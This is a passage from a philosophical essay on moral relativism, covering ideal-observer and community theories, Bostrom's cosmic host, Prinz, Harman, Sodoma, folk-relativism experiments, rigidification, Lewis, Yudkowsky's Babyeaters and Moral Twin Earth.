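But the word "sophisticated" could bring back an egocentric element if speakers judge sophistication relative to their own group. A man who is tall for a jockey may likewise be short for a basketball player. Aliens with a far richer social life than ours might call humans socially unsophisticated and exclude us from the community, while we would include ourselves. The two species would then be using the same name for communities with different membership rules, and the theory would become relativist. To prevent this, the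 theorist has to say which abilities and dispositions a judge must have, and how much of each is enough, without comparing the judge to the speaker.

### Why the planner's approval is unnecessary

The planner is a rational agent, but it has no investment in a shared life, so it is outside the community. Its failure to disapprove of torture therefore does not count against the claim that torture is wrong.

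The exclusion makes a large difference because, under the formula, an act is wrong only if all the judges would disapprove of it. If every rational agent were a judge, a single planner that felt nothing would be enough to prevent this. For almost any cruelty, we can imagine a rational agent who would welcome it because it serves their aims. A theorist who included every rational agent would have to show that they would come to share a moral outlook despite their different aims, or accept that almost nothing is wrong. Some philosophers think that reason does lead every agent to such an outlook. The community theorist doesn't need to settle this, because on her view moral truth depends only on the judges in the community.

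The standard applies to the planner even though the planner is left out of the community. When the planner tortures a stranger to win the onlooker's help, its act is wrong if the judges would disapprove of it. Similarly, a tourist must obey a town's speed limit even though he can't vote in its elections, so someone can be subject to a standard without helping to set it. The comparison is imperfect because the tourist came under the town's laws by driving into it, while the moral standard applies to the planner wherever it is.

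The alien is a harder case than the planner because it probably belongs to the community. If it learned everything relevant, reflected on it with the others and still felt nothing about a stranger's pain, the judges would be divided and the torture would be neither good nor wrong. The theorist could require only that nearly all of the judges disapprove. But she would then have to decide how to count them, and the result might depend on whether each individual or each species gets one vote. So on the community view, the theorist can ignore the indifference of beings that live for a private goal, but not the indifference of beings whose social life is as developed as ours.

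### Knowing that an act is wrong without caring

On this view, knowing that torture is wrong means knowing how certain beings would respond to it. The planner is excellent at prediction, so it could study social creatures and work out that, once informed, they would disapprove of torturing strangers. It would then know that its own act was wrong, and might know this better than most of the people who are horrified by it.

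This knowledge need not give the planner a new aim, just as a zoologist can learn which sounds distress bats without coming to want to spare them. The planner wants to count sand, and it has learned how beings it does not care about react. That fact may be useful because social creatures tend to retaliate against those whose acts they condemn, and the planner may decide to torture in secret.

R. M. Hare, who thought that a sincere moral judgement commits a person to acting on it, would object that the planner has not really judged the act to be wrong and is using the word in inverted commas, to mean "what people call wrong". Railton's description of Knave provides a reply. Knave distinguishes just institutions from those that merely appear just or have a reputation for justice, and his plans depend on telling them apart. Likewise, the planner may think that everyone in a certain city is badly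 informed and so mistaken about what is wrong. It therefore does not use "wrong" to mean "what people call wrong". It uses the word for the same standard as the human being does, but lacks the human being's concern to meet it.

Hare could still say that this concern is part of what "wrong" means. The community theorist has to deny this, at least for outsiders. She can explain why the connection seems so close by pointing out that the people who usually make moral judgements are social beings with the dispositions that the membership rule describes. They rarely meet anyone who understands morality perfectly and feels nothing about it.

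Harman's relativism ties "ought" to the agent's motivating reasons. If Hitler was rationally pursuing his own ends, Harman finds it odd to say that he ought not to have killed six million Jews, though he allows us to say that Hitler was evil. Railton can't see how a theory could let us call someone consummately evil but not say that he ought not to have acted as he did. He suspects that philosophers insist that everyone has a reason to be moral because they fear that morality would otherwise lose its authority. He replies that this would happen only if moral requirements could not apply to people who lack a reason to obey them, in which case anyone could escape a duty by having knavish desires. The community theorist can likewise say that the planner's indifference affects what it has reason to do, but not whether the torture is wrong.

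### Bostrom's cosmic host

A standard can reach beyond humanity in other ways. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, a draft that is largely a list of conjectures, suggests that the universe may contain norms on the largest scale. They would come from a "cosmic host", the being or beings whose preferences and agreements dominate the cosmos. Its members might be civilisations that span galaxies, superintelligent machines, the operators of a simulation we live in, or gods.

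Bostrom thinks that a cosmic host probably exists. An infinite universe would contain infinitely many advanced civilisations, for example, and if we live in a simulation then somebody must be running it. He is less definite about whether its members share any norms. They might develop similar preferences as they become more enlightened or technologically advanced. Or they might keep different preferences but reach agreements, even without contact, by each predicting what the others would do.

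Bostrom suggests several ways in which cosmic norms could matter morally. They might be part of what morality consists in, perhaps after some idealisation. If morality is independent of them, we might still owe the host some deference, as a guest follows the rules of the house even when they seem odd. Or the host might know more about morality than we do, since its members surpass us in nearly every other kind of knowledge. The Euthyphro question applies here as it did to the gods. The host's agreement helps to make acts right if its norms are part of morality, but acts are right independently of that agreement if the host only knows better. Bostrom leaves both possibilities open, and adds that it may be unwise to offend the powerful.

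If cosmic norms constitute morality, then morality is not relativist in the sense that matters here, because the host is the same whoever speaks. But the host's membership rule is very different from that of the community of social judges. A being belongs to the host because its preferences carry weight in the cosmos, even if it is not social and has no interest in how others fare. A planner that had set a thousand galaxies to counting sand could therefore be a leading member of the host and still be outside the community. A species of thoughtful, affectionate creatures who never left their own planet might belong to the community but not to the host.

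The host and the community also reach agreement differently. A host made up entirely of powerful planners, each wanting only to count a different kind of thing, might agree not to interfere with one another's galaxies. Each might keep the agreement only because war would slow its counting. This treaty would not forbid torturing a stranger, so if such treaties constituted morality, the torture would not be wrong. The community's verdict does not depend on a treaty between the strong. Idealising the host's norms in some way might bring its verdict closer to the community's, but a planner that became better informed and calmer would still want only to count.

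Bostrom leaves open whether members would have an equal say. He lists schemes that give one vote to each person, one vote for each unit of available energy, or more votes to more powerful civilisations, and he warns us not to insist on whichever seems fairest to us. That is reasonable advice for a newcomer who has to get along with established powers. It is harder to accept that a vote weighted by power determines which acts are wrong, because the stronger members could then make an act permissible by becoming stronger still.

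Cosmic norms also require the host to exist, while the community of informed, social judges is hypothetical. If human beings were alone in the universe, the claim that such judges would disapprove of torture could still be true. An online reply to Bostrom, *What can we say about the cosmic host*, objects that his idea rests on poorly grounded assumptions about what advanced minds would want, whether aliens would be rational and expansionist, and whether such different minds would come to think alike. The community view assumes nothing about expansion, since its judges need not exist. But it does depend on how minds unlike ours would respond to cruelty, and we have never encountered such minds.

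## Relativism based on actual human feelings

The community of informed, social judges is hypothetical, so nobody can check how its members would respond. A theorist could avoid this problem by starting from feelings that people already have, as Jesse Prinz does in *Naturalizing Metaethics*. He argues that moral judgements consist of emotions, that people's emotions differ because of their upbringing, and that moral truth therefore varies with who is judging. He regards this conclusion as provisional. His main aim is to show that experiments can help answer metaethical questions, and he describes some of his own as exploratory pilot studies.

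### From emotions to relativism

Prinz uses the word "sentiment" for a lasting disposition to feel certain emotions about a kind of act. Someone with a sentiment against theft feels angry when other people steal and guilty when she steals. When she thinks about a particular theft, the sentiment normally produces one of these emotions. Prinz holds that this emotion is her judgement that the theft was wrong, rather than a reaction to a judgement she has already made.

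The emotions people feel about their own acts distinguish moral judgements from other dislikes. A man who finds insects revolting feels disgust when he sees someone eat one or swallows one by accident. If he thought eating insects was immoral, he would feel ashamed of having eaten one, and might want to hide it or make amends.

Prinz rejects the emotive theory, on which "stealing is wrong" is no more true or false than "Disco sucks!", because he thinks emotions represent things. The function of sadness is to arise when we lose something, so it is a mistake to be sad when nothing has been lost. Similarly, someone who calls a food "icky" both expresses a feeling and attributes a property to the food.

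Prinz then asks what property people attribute to an act when they feel a moral emotion about it. People condemn theft, insults, invasions of privacy, indecent exposure and much else, and he doubts that these acts have anything in common apart from our reaction to them. Harm, the obvious candidate, does not seem to be necessary for condemnation. Murphy, Haidt and Björklund gave people stories about incest and cannibalism that made it very clear that nobody was harmed, then invited them to reconsider their condemnation, and only 20% changed their minds. Prinz concludes that wrong acts are like funny things, which have in common only that they amuse us.

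A robust realist could reply that there are several ways for an act to be wrong, or that the other 80% were mistaken. Prinz accepts that his argument isn't decisive, but he thinks the realist then has to explain why so many people hold on to an error after reflecting on it.

If wrongness depends on our reactions, it matters who "we" are. Prinz thinks moral emotions are largely learned. Parents punish children for some acts and not others, children imitate the people around them, and disgust at rotten food can spread to conduct. Some values turn up everywhere because no society could survive without them, such as a ban on wanton murder within the group. Beyond that, values vary a great deal. Prinz observes that other societies have accepted everything we condemn, including slavery and torture. His view can be put as a formula:

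*"x is wrong" is true, when S says it, if and only if S is disposed to respond to x with moral emotions such as anger, disgust, guilt or shame.*

S can still make mistakes, for instance if her outrage at a remark really comes from the bitter drink she has just finished. But she does not have to be impartial or fully informed. Prinz leaves open whether S stands for an individual, a subculture or a whole culture. He suggests finding out whether people would change their moral judgements if recognised experts told them they were wrong, as they might about the classification of beetles. He suspects that most people would be less willing to defer to experts about morality than about beetles.

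### The psychological evidence

In one of Prinz's pilot studies, philosophy students read about Fred, who says that smoking marijuana is morally acceptable but feels disgusted when his friends do it and ashamed after trying it himself. When asked, 68.4% said that Fred really thinks it is wrong. Another twenty participants read about Frank, who condemns marijuana but feels no anger, disgust or shame about it, and 89.5% said that he really finds it acceptable. Prinz points out that these results show only what people treat as evidence of someone's moral views, which may not be what those views consist of.

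Brain-imaging studies link moral judgement with emotion more directly. Prinz reports that dozens of them found more activity in areas associated with emotion when people made moral judgements than when they made other kinds. But emotion might follow the judgement rather than constitute it, just as a smoker may reason that cigarettes are dangerous and only then feel anxious about them.

To show that emotions influence judgements, researchers have to change people's emotions and see whether their judgements change too. Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz found that participants given a bitter drink judged moral offences more severely. In experiments by Seidel and Prinz, sounds that made people angry led to harsher judgements of crimes against persons, while sounds that disgusted them led to harsher judgements of acts they considered unnatural. When Eskine gave people the bitter drink but warned them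 not to let it affect their judgement, they were more lenient than a control group.

The bitter-drink result now looks doubtful. Ghelfi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020 with 1,137 participants in eleven samples and found no reliable effect. Even a reliable effect would not show that moral judgements are emotions, because emotions can influence judgements that are not themselves emotions. For example, a bad mood can make a teacher mark essays more harshly.

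Prinz therefore also considers people with reduced emotions. Psychopaths feel little guilt, and he cites evidence that they fail to appreciate what is wrong with their acts. Patients with damage to a part of the brain involved in emotion seem to be counterexamples. Koenigs and colleagues found that these patients could still judge acts by their consequences, and were unusually willing to push one man in front of a trolley to save five people. Prinz replies that they still have strong positive emotions, which could explain why they want to save the five. He acknowledges that no known condition removes all emotion and leaves behaviour otherwise intact, so nobody can run the ideal test.

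It is also unclear what would count against the theory. A tax lawyer may judge her thousandth case of fraud to be wrong without feeling anything. Prinz suggests that such judgements, if they exist, may differ in kind from ordinary moral judgements. But if he can reclassify every unemotional judgement this way, none of them could refute him.

The evidence makes it plausible that emotions play a large part in moral judgement, but an ideal-observer theorist can accept that. She can say that our emotions are moral judgements, and that they are correct when they match those of better-informed, impartial judges. To establish relativism, Prinz also has to argue that idealised judges would not agree, and he expects differences in temperament, age and class to prevent agreement.

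### Harman's visitors from outer space

Gilbert Harman bases his relativism on agreements rather than emotions. In *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975; published in Spanish as *Una defensa del relativismo moral*, 2015), he argues that morality arises when the members of a group reach an agreement, usually an unspoken one. Each member intends to follow certain principles on the understanding that the others intend to follow them too. An act may therefore be wrong in relation to one agreement but not another.

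Harman asks us to imagine that intelligent beings from outer space land on Earth who care nothing for human life or happiness. The fact that an act would hurt one of us gives them no reason to avoid it. Harman thinks it would be odd to say that they ought not to hurt us, or that it would be wrong of them to attack. We would resist them and perhaps try to destroy them, but we would treat them as dangerous enemies rather than as people who are failing to do what they should.

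Harman takes the same view of a contented employee of a criminal organisation called Murder, Inc., who was raised to respect its members and despise everyone else. His assignment is to kill a bank manager named Ortcutt, and moral arguments against the killing would only make him laugh. Harman thinks that telling the man he ought not to do it would misuse the word "ought", because it would imply that our moral considerations carry some weight with him.

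These claims apply only to what Harman calls inner judgements, which are judgements about what someone ought to do or what it is wrong of him to do. We can still call the killer a criminal and say that the killing is wrong or that such things ought not to happen. Similarly, we can call a hurricane terrible without thinking that it ought to have behaved differently.

Harman compares Hitler with Stalin to show that inner judgements sound odd when moral considerations could not have influenced the person, not when the crime is so enormous that "he ought not to have done it" is too weak. Someone with a favourable opinion of Stalin might imagine that he foresaw millions of deaths, dreaded them, and went ahead because he thought the alternative was worse. Moral considerations could have influenced this Stalin, so it sounds much less odd to say that he ought not to have done it, although the number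 of deaths is still enormous.

Harman summarises what a moral "ought" means in a formula with four places:

*Ought (A, D, C, M): given that agent A has motivating attitudes M, and given considerations C, D is the act that A has the best reasons to do.*

Every moral theory has to allow that different considerations, such as a relative's funeral and a promise to attend a meeting, may support different acts. Harman is a relativist because he also makes moral "ought" judgments relative to M, the motivating attitudes. Speakers usually leave M unstated because they assume that they, their listeners and the agent share these attitudes, which Harman traces to a common agreement. But a speaker can refer to attitudes she doesn't share. For example, a spy might tell a friend who has discovered him, "As a citizen you ought to turn me in, but I hope you won't."

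The case of the visitors depends on Harman's assumption that an agent's reasons come from its goals, desires and intentions. He sets aside without argument the Kantian view that reason itself can supply a motive. If Kant was right, the visitors might have a reason to spare us.

Harman's link between "ought" and the agent's reasons also affects how he identifies relativists. In *Relativism, Truth, and Testing*, he describes asking students about invulnerable Martians who have no reason at all to refrain from harming people. Some students deny that it would be wrong of the Martians to harm us. Others call it wrong but back down when he reminds them that the Martians have no reason to refrain. Harman considers both groups relativists. A third group of students say they thought he meant no self-interested reason, and insist that the Martians must have a moral reason. He considers these students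 non-relativists.

Harman's examples leave out a student who says that the Martians have no reason to refrain from harming us but that it would still be wrong of them to do so. Railton takes this position on Hume's knave, and the community theorist takes it on the planner. Harman would not count them as absolutists, because he defines absolutism as the view that a single set of moral demands applies to everyone and that everyone has strong reasons to follow it. Firth's definition requires only the single standard. So even if Harman is right that the Martians have no reason to spare us, it does not follow that moral truth varies with the speaker.

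Prinz's theory has a different implication for the visitors. If wrongness depends on the speaker's sentiments, a human can truly say that it would be wrong of the visitors to attack, whatever they care about. A visitor with sentiments of its own might also truly deny this.

### What the view gains, and Wong's limit

This kind of relativism needs very little metaphysics. It requires no moral facts beyond the facts that people have emotions, make agreements and bring up children. Its defenders do not have to predict what an omniscient being would feel, or how an alien species would respond after reflection.

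Prinz's theory also explains why moral judgements move us. If a moral judgement is itself an emotion, it already includes some motivation to act. The community theorist, by contrast, has to admit that the planner could know an act is wrong and not care. On Prinz's view, the planner could report that human beings condemn torture but could not condemn it, because the planner lacks the emotions. Prinz can therefore accept much of what Hare said about people who use "wrong" in inverted commas.

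Moral talk seems to require something that is objective and also motivates us in this way. J. L. Mackie thought that nothing could be both objective and motivating in this way, and he concluded that all moral judgements are false. Prinz replies that the claim to objectivity is optional. He asked students to suppose that scientists had found that the things people call immoral fall into two kinds. Among them, 75% thought that reacting to both kinds in the same way was enough to make both immoral. The figure was the same for "red" and 90% for "humorous". For "tuberculosis" and "beetle", most preferred to replace the word with two new ones (55% and 65%). These differences go in the direction Prinz expects, but 55% is a narrow majority. Learning that there are two kinds of immoral acts is also not the same as learning that immorality depends on us.

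The most obvious objection to this view is that it seems to allow anything. If a society trained its members to enjoy random killing, random killing would be permissible by their standard. The American philosopher David Wong defends a more limited relativism, on which moralities exist to serve certain functions, such as regulating conflicts between people, and an adequate morality has to serve them. Many moralities might meet this requirement, including some that conflict with each other. But a code that left its followers unable to live together would be inadequate, even if they sincerely felt bound by it.

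How much Wong's limit excludes depends on how one describes morality's jobs. A slave society may be orderly and productive for centuries, so a morality that permits slavery could pass if the job is just to keep order. If the job is to make cooperation acceptable to everyone involved, such a morality fails, but that requirement already resembles a moral standard. Also, because the limit comes from human needs, it gives no direct guidance about a morality for beings that reproduce, compete and depend on each other in quite different ways.

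### Criticism and moral progress

A relativist can criticise other societies. On Prinz's account, a woman who has a sentiment against slavery speaks truly when she calls a distant society's slavery wrong. But a slaveholder there who calls it permissible also speaks truly if he has no such sentiment. She can oppose him and try to change how he feels, but she can't say that he has made a moral mistake unless he has misunderstood his own sentiments or the facts.

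Moral progress raises a similar difficulty. Prinz notes that attitudes to slavery changed with the industrial revolution and that women's suffrage came with a world war. He thinks arguments for these reforms persuaded people only once social conditions had made their premises believable. Before industrialisation, the idea that everyone is born free and equal might have seemed obviously false. He adds that theories of racial inferiority appeared late in the history of slavery, so correcting false beliefs about race cannot fully explain its abolition.

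Railton also explains moral change through social pressure, but he can say that abolition was an improvement because it took account of interests that slavery ignored. On Prinz's view, abolition is an improvement by the standards we have now. But any society can say that about its latest change, including one that has just brought slavery back. Wong can say more, because he can ask whether the new morality serves its purpose better than the old one.

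### Are moral disputes negotiations?

Relativists often cite disagreements between societies as evidence for their view, but their view makes those disagreements hard to describe. Sodoma (2021) presents this as a dilemma in *Moral Relativism, Metalinguistic Negotiation, and the Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*. Relativists hold that different moral systems give conflicting verdicts but are in some sense on a par. If Ines and Karl really disagree about the doctor who hid a fatal diagnosis, it seems that one of them must be mistaken and that their systems are not on a par. If they don't really disagree, their verdicts don't conflict.

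Harman says that both speakers in such cases can be right, just as "I am sick" can be true when one person says it and false when another does. But then Ines and Karl would have little to argue about, like two people describing their own health.

Sodoma considers several ways for relativists to avoid the dilemma. Carol Rovane and David Velleman deny that members of different communities really disagree, and try to explain in some other way why their views are incompatible. Max Kölbel thinks they do disagree but neither need be at fault, because the same claim can be true from one perspective and false from another. Harman and Wong both suggest that the conflict is between the attitudes people express, even when what they assert is compatible.

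Sodoma objects that none of these answers explains why a moral disagreement should make us think again. Suppose some friends split a restaurant bill, and one works out that each share is $43 while another gets $45. Both have a reason to check their sums. But if one likes liquorice and the other hates it, neither has anything to check. Moral disagreements seem to matter more than disagreements about liquorice, even when we disagree with people from a distant society.

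Her solution borrows David Plunkett and Tim Sundell's idea of metalinguistic negotiation, in which people use a word to argue for how it should be used. Two cooks who agree on how hot a chilli is may still argue about whether it is "spicy", because they are settling how hot their dinner should be. People who argue about whether waterboarding is torture may know exactly what it involves but define torture differently. On this account, Ines and Karl each speak truly by their own community's standards, but each is also recommending those standards as the ones "right" should stand for.

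Most people would deny that their moral arguments are about words. Sodoma replies that speakers can use a language well and still be wrong about how it works, and that a dispute about a word can be important. For example, what counts as torture affects what governments do to prisoners. The two sides don't need to cook together or live under the same government to have a reason to argue, since people can argue in order to learn from each other.

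We can test the proposal by replacing "right" with two words. Let "right-I" mean permitted by the standards of Ines's community, and "right-K" mean permitted by the standards of Karl's. Ines and Karl agree that hiding the diagnosis was right-I and not right-K, so they have no dispute about the words. But they would surely still disagree about whether doctors should hide such diagnoses. They care about which standard people should live by, and the word "right" matters to them only because people use it to guide their behaviour.

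Sodoma's account can accommodate this. She follows Plunkett and Sundell in holding that moral words have a role in how we decide to treat other people and what we hold each other responsible for. One standard may suit that role better than another, so Ines or Karl could be mistaken even though each speaks truly by their own standard. If both standards suit it equally well, neither person is mistaken. Sodoma therefore accepts that moral systems are equally valid only when they fulfil their function equally well.

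But the answer to "which standard suits the role better?" may itself be relative. If it depends on the sentiments of whoever is asking, Ines and Karl can again both be right, and the original problem returns. If it is the same for everyone, an important part of morality is not relative. The negotiation reply therefore works well for relativists like Wong, who already believe that every morality has a function, but less well for someone who thinks that moral truth depends only on actual feelings.

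It also works less well for beings that do not need each other. Humans and aliens who had to share a planet might have reason to negotiate a common standard, but Harman's visitors could ignore an invitation to do so.

### Do ordinary people accept relativism?

Philosophers have often assumed that ordinary people reject relativism, and early experiments supported them. Shaun Nichols asked people about two characters who disagreed over whether it is okay to hit others just because you feel like it, and about 78% said that one was right and the other wrong. But Sarkissian, Park and colleagues, in *Folk Moral Relativism* (2011), suspected that participants in these studies were imagining two people from their own society. If two neighbours disagree about whether January is a winter month, most of us would say that one of them must be wrong, but we wouldn't say the same if one of them were disagreeing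 with someone in Australia.

In their first study, 223 students at Baruch College in New York read about a man who kills his youngest child because he finds the child unattractive, and another who stabs a passer-by to test a new knife. In each case a classmate thinks the act is wrong and someone else thinks it is permissible. For some students, the other person was Sam, an ordinary student at their college. For others it was a Mamilon, from an isolated Amazonian tribe with a warrior culture. For the rest it was a Pentar, an extraterrestrial from a species with no interest in friendship or love, whose main goal is to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe. The students then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that at least one of the two judges must be wrong.

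The researchers also gave all three versions to 61 students at the College of Charleston, to see whether their answers would still differ when they could compare the cases. The answers still differed, but by less.

| Who thinks the act is permissible | Each student saw one version (223 students) | Each student saw all three (61 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Sam, a fellow student | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| A Mamilon | 4.4 | 4.3 |
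| A Pentar | 3.2 | 3.7 |

A study of 151 students in Singapore found the same pattern more weakly, so it is not limited to Americans. In another study, 118 students learned that the killer and the stabber were either American or Algerian. The agent's nationality made no overall difference, but the identity of the person judging the act still did. That fits a theory like Prinz's, in which truth depends on the judge's standards, better than one like Harman's, which focuses on the agent's motives. But all the agents were human, so the study did not test Harman's claim about visitors from space.

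Sarkissian and colleagues then checked whether students were relativists about everything. They told 88 students at Duke University about disagreements between a classmate and a Mamilon. On average, the students rated their agreement that someone must be wrong at 3.3 when the disagreement was moral, such as one about robbing the Red Cross to pay for a holiday. The average was 5.5 when the disagreement was about whether pasta grows on trees or whether Napoleon flew into battle in a helicopter.

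Finally, they asked 90 Duke students either whether at least one belief must be "incorrect" or whether at least one person must lack a good reason for their belief. They wanted to rule out that students who said neither judge was wrong meant only that both were being reasonable. On the question about incorrect beliefs, the averages were 2.93 for moral cases and 4.67 for factual ones. On the question about good reasons, they were 4.4 for moral cases and 3.0 for factual ones. The students evidently distinguished whether a belief was true from whether someone had a good reason to hold it.

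But 4.67 is a strangely low score for the factual cases. Hardly anyone thinks it could be true for a Mamilon that Napoleon had a helicopter, so nearly everyone should have agreed strongly that one belief was incorrect. Some students must have understood the question differently, and they may have done the same in the moral cases.

Sodoma points out that most of the averages for distant judges are near the middle of the scale, which is not a clear endorsement of relativism. She suggests that people see such disagreements as a possible but not certain sign of error, as her own account predicts. An average near the middle could also come from a divided group. In the first study, the standard deviations were all above 2 points on a 7-point scale, so many students must have chosen answers well away from the average. Sodoma also mentions Thomas Pölzler and Jennifer Wright's concern that people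 may have no settled view about whether morality is objective, and adds that unrealistic characters like the Pentars could make people's answers harder to interpret.

Another problem with the Pentar case is that a being that cares only about pentagons may not mean what we mean when it calls killing a child "morally permissible". It might mean only that the killing does not reduce the number of pentagons. A student who interprets the Pentar this way can say that neither judge is wrong, because they are talking about different things, and still believe that a single standard determines whether the killing is wrong. The community theorist could give the same answer. To rule out this interpretation, the researchers would have needed to specify that the Pentar uses "permissible" for the same standard as the classmate and reaches the opposite verdict.

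## Making actual human responses the fixed standard

On Prinz's theory, moral truth depends on the feelings of whoever is judging, so it changes when those feelings change. A theorist can agree that morality comes from human feelings but deny that it would change with them, by taking the feelings people actually have as the standard and applying it everywhere, even to imaginary societies whose members feel differently. This fits the conviction that slavery would remain immoral even if everyone came to accept it, which *Moral Value, Response-Dependence, and Rigid Designation* (2020) counts as part of our notion of morality.

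### The cruelty pill

Suppose everyone takes a pill that makes them enjoy cruelty and approve of it, however calmly they reflect and however much they know. The pill changes only the people judging cruelty, and the victims suffer no less than before. If it lessened their suffering, the acts themselves would be different, and the same standard might give a new verdict on them.

Whether cruelty would then be good depends on one word:

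*Without "actually": x is good in a possible world if and only if the people in that world would approve of x.*

*With "actually": x is good in a possible world if and only if people as they actually are would approve of x.*

Under the first formula, cruelty is good in the pill world because the people there approve of it. The second formula uses the responses of people in the real world, who have never taken the pill. They would disapprove of the same acts, so under the second formula cruelty is not good in the pill world.

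"Actually" has this effect because it refers to the real world even within a description of an imaginary one. An expression is rigid if it picks out the same thing in every possible world, and rigidification makes a flexible expression rigid. López de Sa (2006), in *The Case against Evaluative Realism*, gives an example from colour. If human eyes normally worked differently, "normal human perceivers" would apply to people with those eyes, but "normal human perceivers as they actually are" would still pick out people with eyes like ours.

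The two formulas agree about everything in the real world, so no survey of people's attitudes could decide between them. López de Sa suggests imagining that our responses changed and asking how we would describe the result. If our sense of humour changed and *The Simpsons* no longer amused anyone, most of us would say that it was no longer funny. "Funny" is therefore flexible, and so, he thinks, are "tasty", "comfortable" and "fashionable". He believes that moral words are flexible too, but admits that his case rests on intuitions that other people may not share. Many people will not share them about cruelty, because although a joke that amuses nobody has lost its point, cruelty in the pill world still hurts its victims.

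The pill world is imaginary, but if a company really sold the pill next year, its customers would be actual people, and "people as they actually are" might include them. The theorist therefore has to fix a time as well as a world, and no date is obviously the right one. Many people in the eighteenth century approved of slavery, and a standard based on their responses might have permitted it. If each generation uses its own responses, moral truth will depend on when someone speaks. Idealisation could remove this variation only if better information would have led different generations to the same view.

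Rigidification also makes no difference to what the pill-takers can truly say in their own language:

| Who judges cruelty, and where | Without "actually" | With "actually" |
|---|---|---|
| We judge cruelty in our world | Not good | Not good |
| We judge cruelty in the pill world | Good | Not good |
| Pill-takers judge cruelty in the pill world | Good | Good |

When the pill-takers say "people as they actually are", they refer to people in their own world. They therefore speak truly when they call cruelty "good", and we speak truly when we say it is not. Like "here" or "I", "actually" refers to different things depending on who uses it, so a formula that contains it does not clearly pass Firth's test for absolutism. The theorist can pass the test by replacing "people as they actually are" with a detailed description of the human sensibility. If the pill-takers used "good" in this sense,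 they would be mistaken to call cruelty good, but they would have little reason to use the word this way.

### Wiggins, McDowell and Lewis

Yates writes in *Response-Dependence* (2008) that response-dependence allows a "qualified realism" about moral values. The British philosopher David Wiggins defended this kind of view in his 1987 essay "A Sensible Subjectivism?", partly in answer to Bertrand Russell. Russell could not refute the claim that values are subjective, but he could not believe that the only thing wrong with wanton cruelty was that he disliked it. Wiggins replied that cruelty is wrong because it does not call for approval, given the responses people actually have and have examined together. We would not care about cruelty if we had a different nature, but he did not think this would make cruelty acceptable.

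Wiggins did not offer this as a definition, because he thought we can explain a property such as being funny only by pointing to the response that suits it, and can explain the response only by pointing to the property. The two develop together as people argue about what is really funny and learn to find new things amusing. The explanation is circular, but we can still learn something from it about how humour works.

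The philosopher John McDowell compared values with colours in "Values and Secondary Qualities" (1985), but he thought that moral values merit our responses, whereas a red thing causes us to see red. Danger is similar to moral value in this respect, since a dangerous thing merits fear whether or not we feel any. McDowell can therefore say that the pill-takers approve of something that does not merit approval. But we judge what merits approval from within our own moral outlook, and the pill-takers could make the corresponding claim from within theirs.

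In a thesis on McDowell, Patkowski argues that McDowell's view leads to relativism. She reads him as basing moral values on dispositions that are shared, actual, local and species-wide. "Local" and "species-wide" have conflicting implications, because two human societies can have different moral truths if the dispositions come from local practices, but not if they belong to the whole species.

In the 1989 symposium by Smith and colleagues, the American philosopher David Lewis proposed a more explicit definition, on which values are whatever we would tend to value under ideal conditions. Nolan (2021) explains its terms in *What Would Lewis Do?*. To value something is to desire to desire it, so a smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes he didn't want one does not value smoking. Likewise, the pill would have to make people want to want cruelty, not just enjoy it. Conditions are ideal when we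 imagine the thing as fully and vividly as we can.

Lewis left open who "we" are. If all human beings would value the same things under ideal conditions, "we" can mean humanity. If they would not, it has to mean a smaller group, and at the extreme, as Nolan notes, only the person speaking. Egan's *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value* (2012) describes this lack of convergence as a recurring problem for dispositional theories. Rigidification can't solve it, because if people actually respond differently, adding "as we actually are" makes those differences part of the standard.

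Lewis was also unimpressed by rigidification itself. He pointed out that we might have been disposed to value seasickness and petty sleaze. We would then have used the word "value" much as we do now, and would have spoken truly in calling these things values. He thought that adding "actual" to the definition made this worry harder to state but did not remove it. This is the same problem as the one in the last row of the table.

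But Lewis did defend the link between values and our dispositions. *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value* (Svavarsdóttir, 2020) quotes a passage in which he denied that values could differ from what we are disposed to value, and asked anyone who disagreed to describe in detail how they might. Svavarsdóttir suggests someone who cares a lot about having a spotless home but doubts that it is of great value. Lewis could answer that this person wants a clean home without wanting to want one. That answer would fail if she were happy to care about it and still doubted that it was of great value.

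### Yudkowsky's aliens

The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky treats the last row of the table differently, denying that beings with values very different from ours are talking about morality at all. In the discussion of an online post, *Strong moral realism, meta-ethics and pseudo-questions*, he uses the example of the Babyeaters, an alien species from one of his stories who think it right to eat their own young. If a human says that eating babies is immoral and a computer translates the alien's reply as "No, it's moral", Yudkowsky blames the translation. The human is talking about morality, which has to do with saving babies, and the alien is talking about something else, which he calls babyeating. With a better translation, the two would agree about what is moral and what is babyeating, and would differ only in which of these moves them to act.

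Yudkowsky denies that this makes him a relativist. He thinks we should save a child because children should live and be happy, and this reason does not refer to human beings. In his view, facts about the human mind explain why we find the reason compelling, but they do not make it a good one. Eating babies would still be wrong even if someone altered every human being to enjoy it.

This gives the same verdict on the pill as the formula with "actually", but for a different reason. In that formula, human approval makes an act good. For Yudkowsky, human psychology helps explain which standard the word "right" refers to, but the standard determines which acts are right. He is therefore closer to Socrates on the Euthyphro question than a response-dependence theorist is.

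Yudkowsky's critics in the discussion accept that the standard would stay the same if people changed. They ask why he singles out this standard when there are so many others, and suggest the only answer is that humans happen to have it. An alien who learned that we call our standard "morality" would have no reason to adopt it. One critic says he uses "morality" for what other relativists would call "the morality that humans in fact have".

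Another critic replaces the aliens with Spaniards who seem to disagree with us about morality. One could say that they are really talking about family, duty and honour, and that "morality" mistranslates their word. A defender of slavery could likewise say that abolitionists are talking about "abolitionism", not morality. Both claims are absurd, so Yudkowsky needs a way to distinguish a bad translation from a real disagreement. He could say that humans share enough of a standard for the defender of slavery to discover his mistake by reflecting on it, and that the Babyeaters don't share that standard. But then whether any two people are talking about the same thing is an empirical question.

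### Moral Twin Earth

The philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons adapted Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth into a thought experiment that is hard for views like these to accommodate. In Putnam's story, Twin Earth is a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its lakes, which its inhabitants call "water", is a chemical other than H2O. If a visitor from Earth says "Water is H2O" and a local says "Water is not H2O", most people think both are right, because each is talking about the liquid on their own planet.

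Horgan and Timmons imagine two planets whose inhabitants use moral words differently. Dogramaci (2021), in *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?*, retells the story using names from Robert Williams. On Utilitas, people blame someone who could have produced more happiness. On Kantopia, they blame someone who acts in a way he could not will everyone to act. Horgan and Timmons suggest such a difference might come from temperament, with one population more prone to guilt and less to sympathy. On both planets, people use "wrong" to criticise each other and decide what to do.

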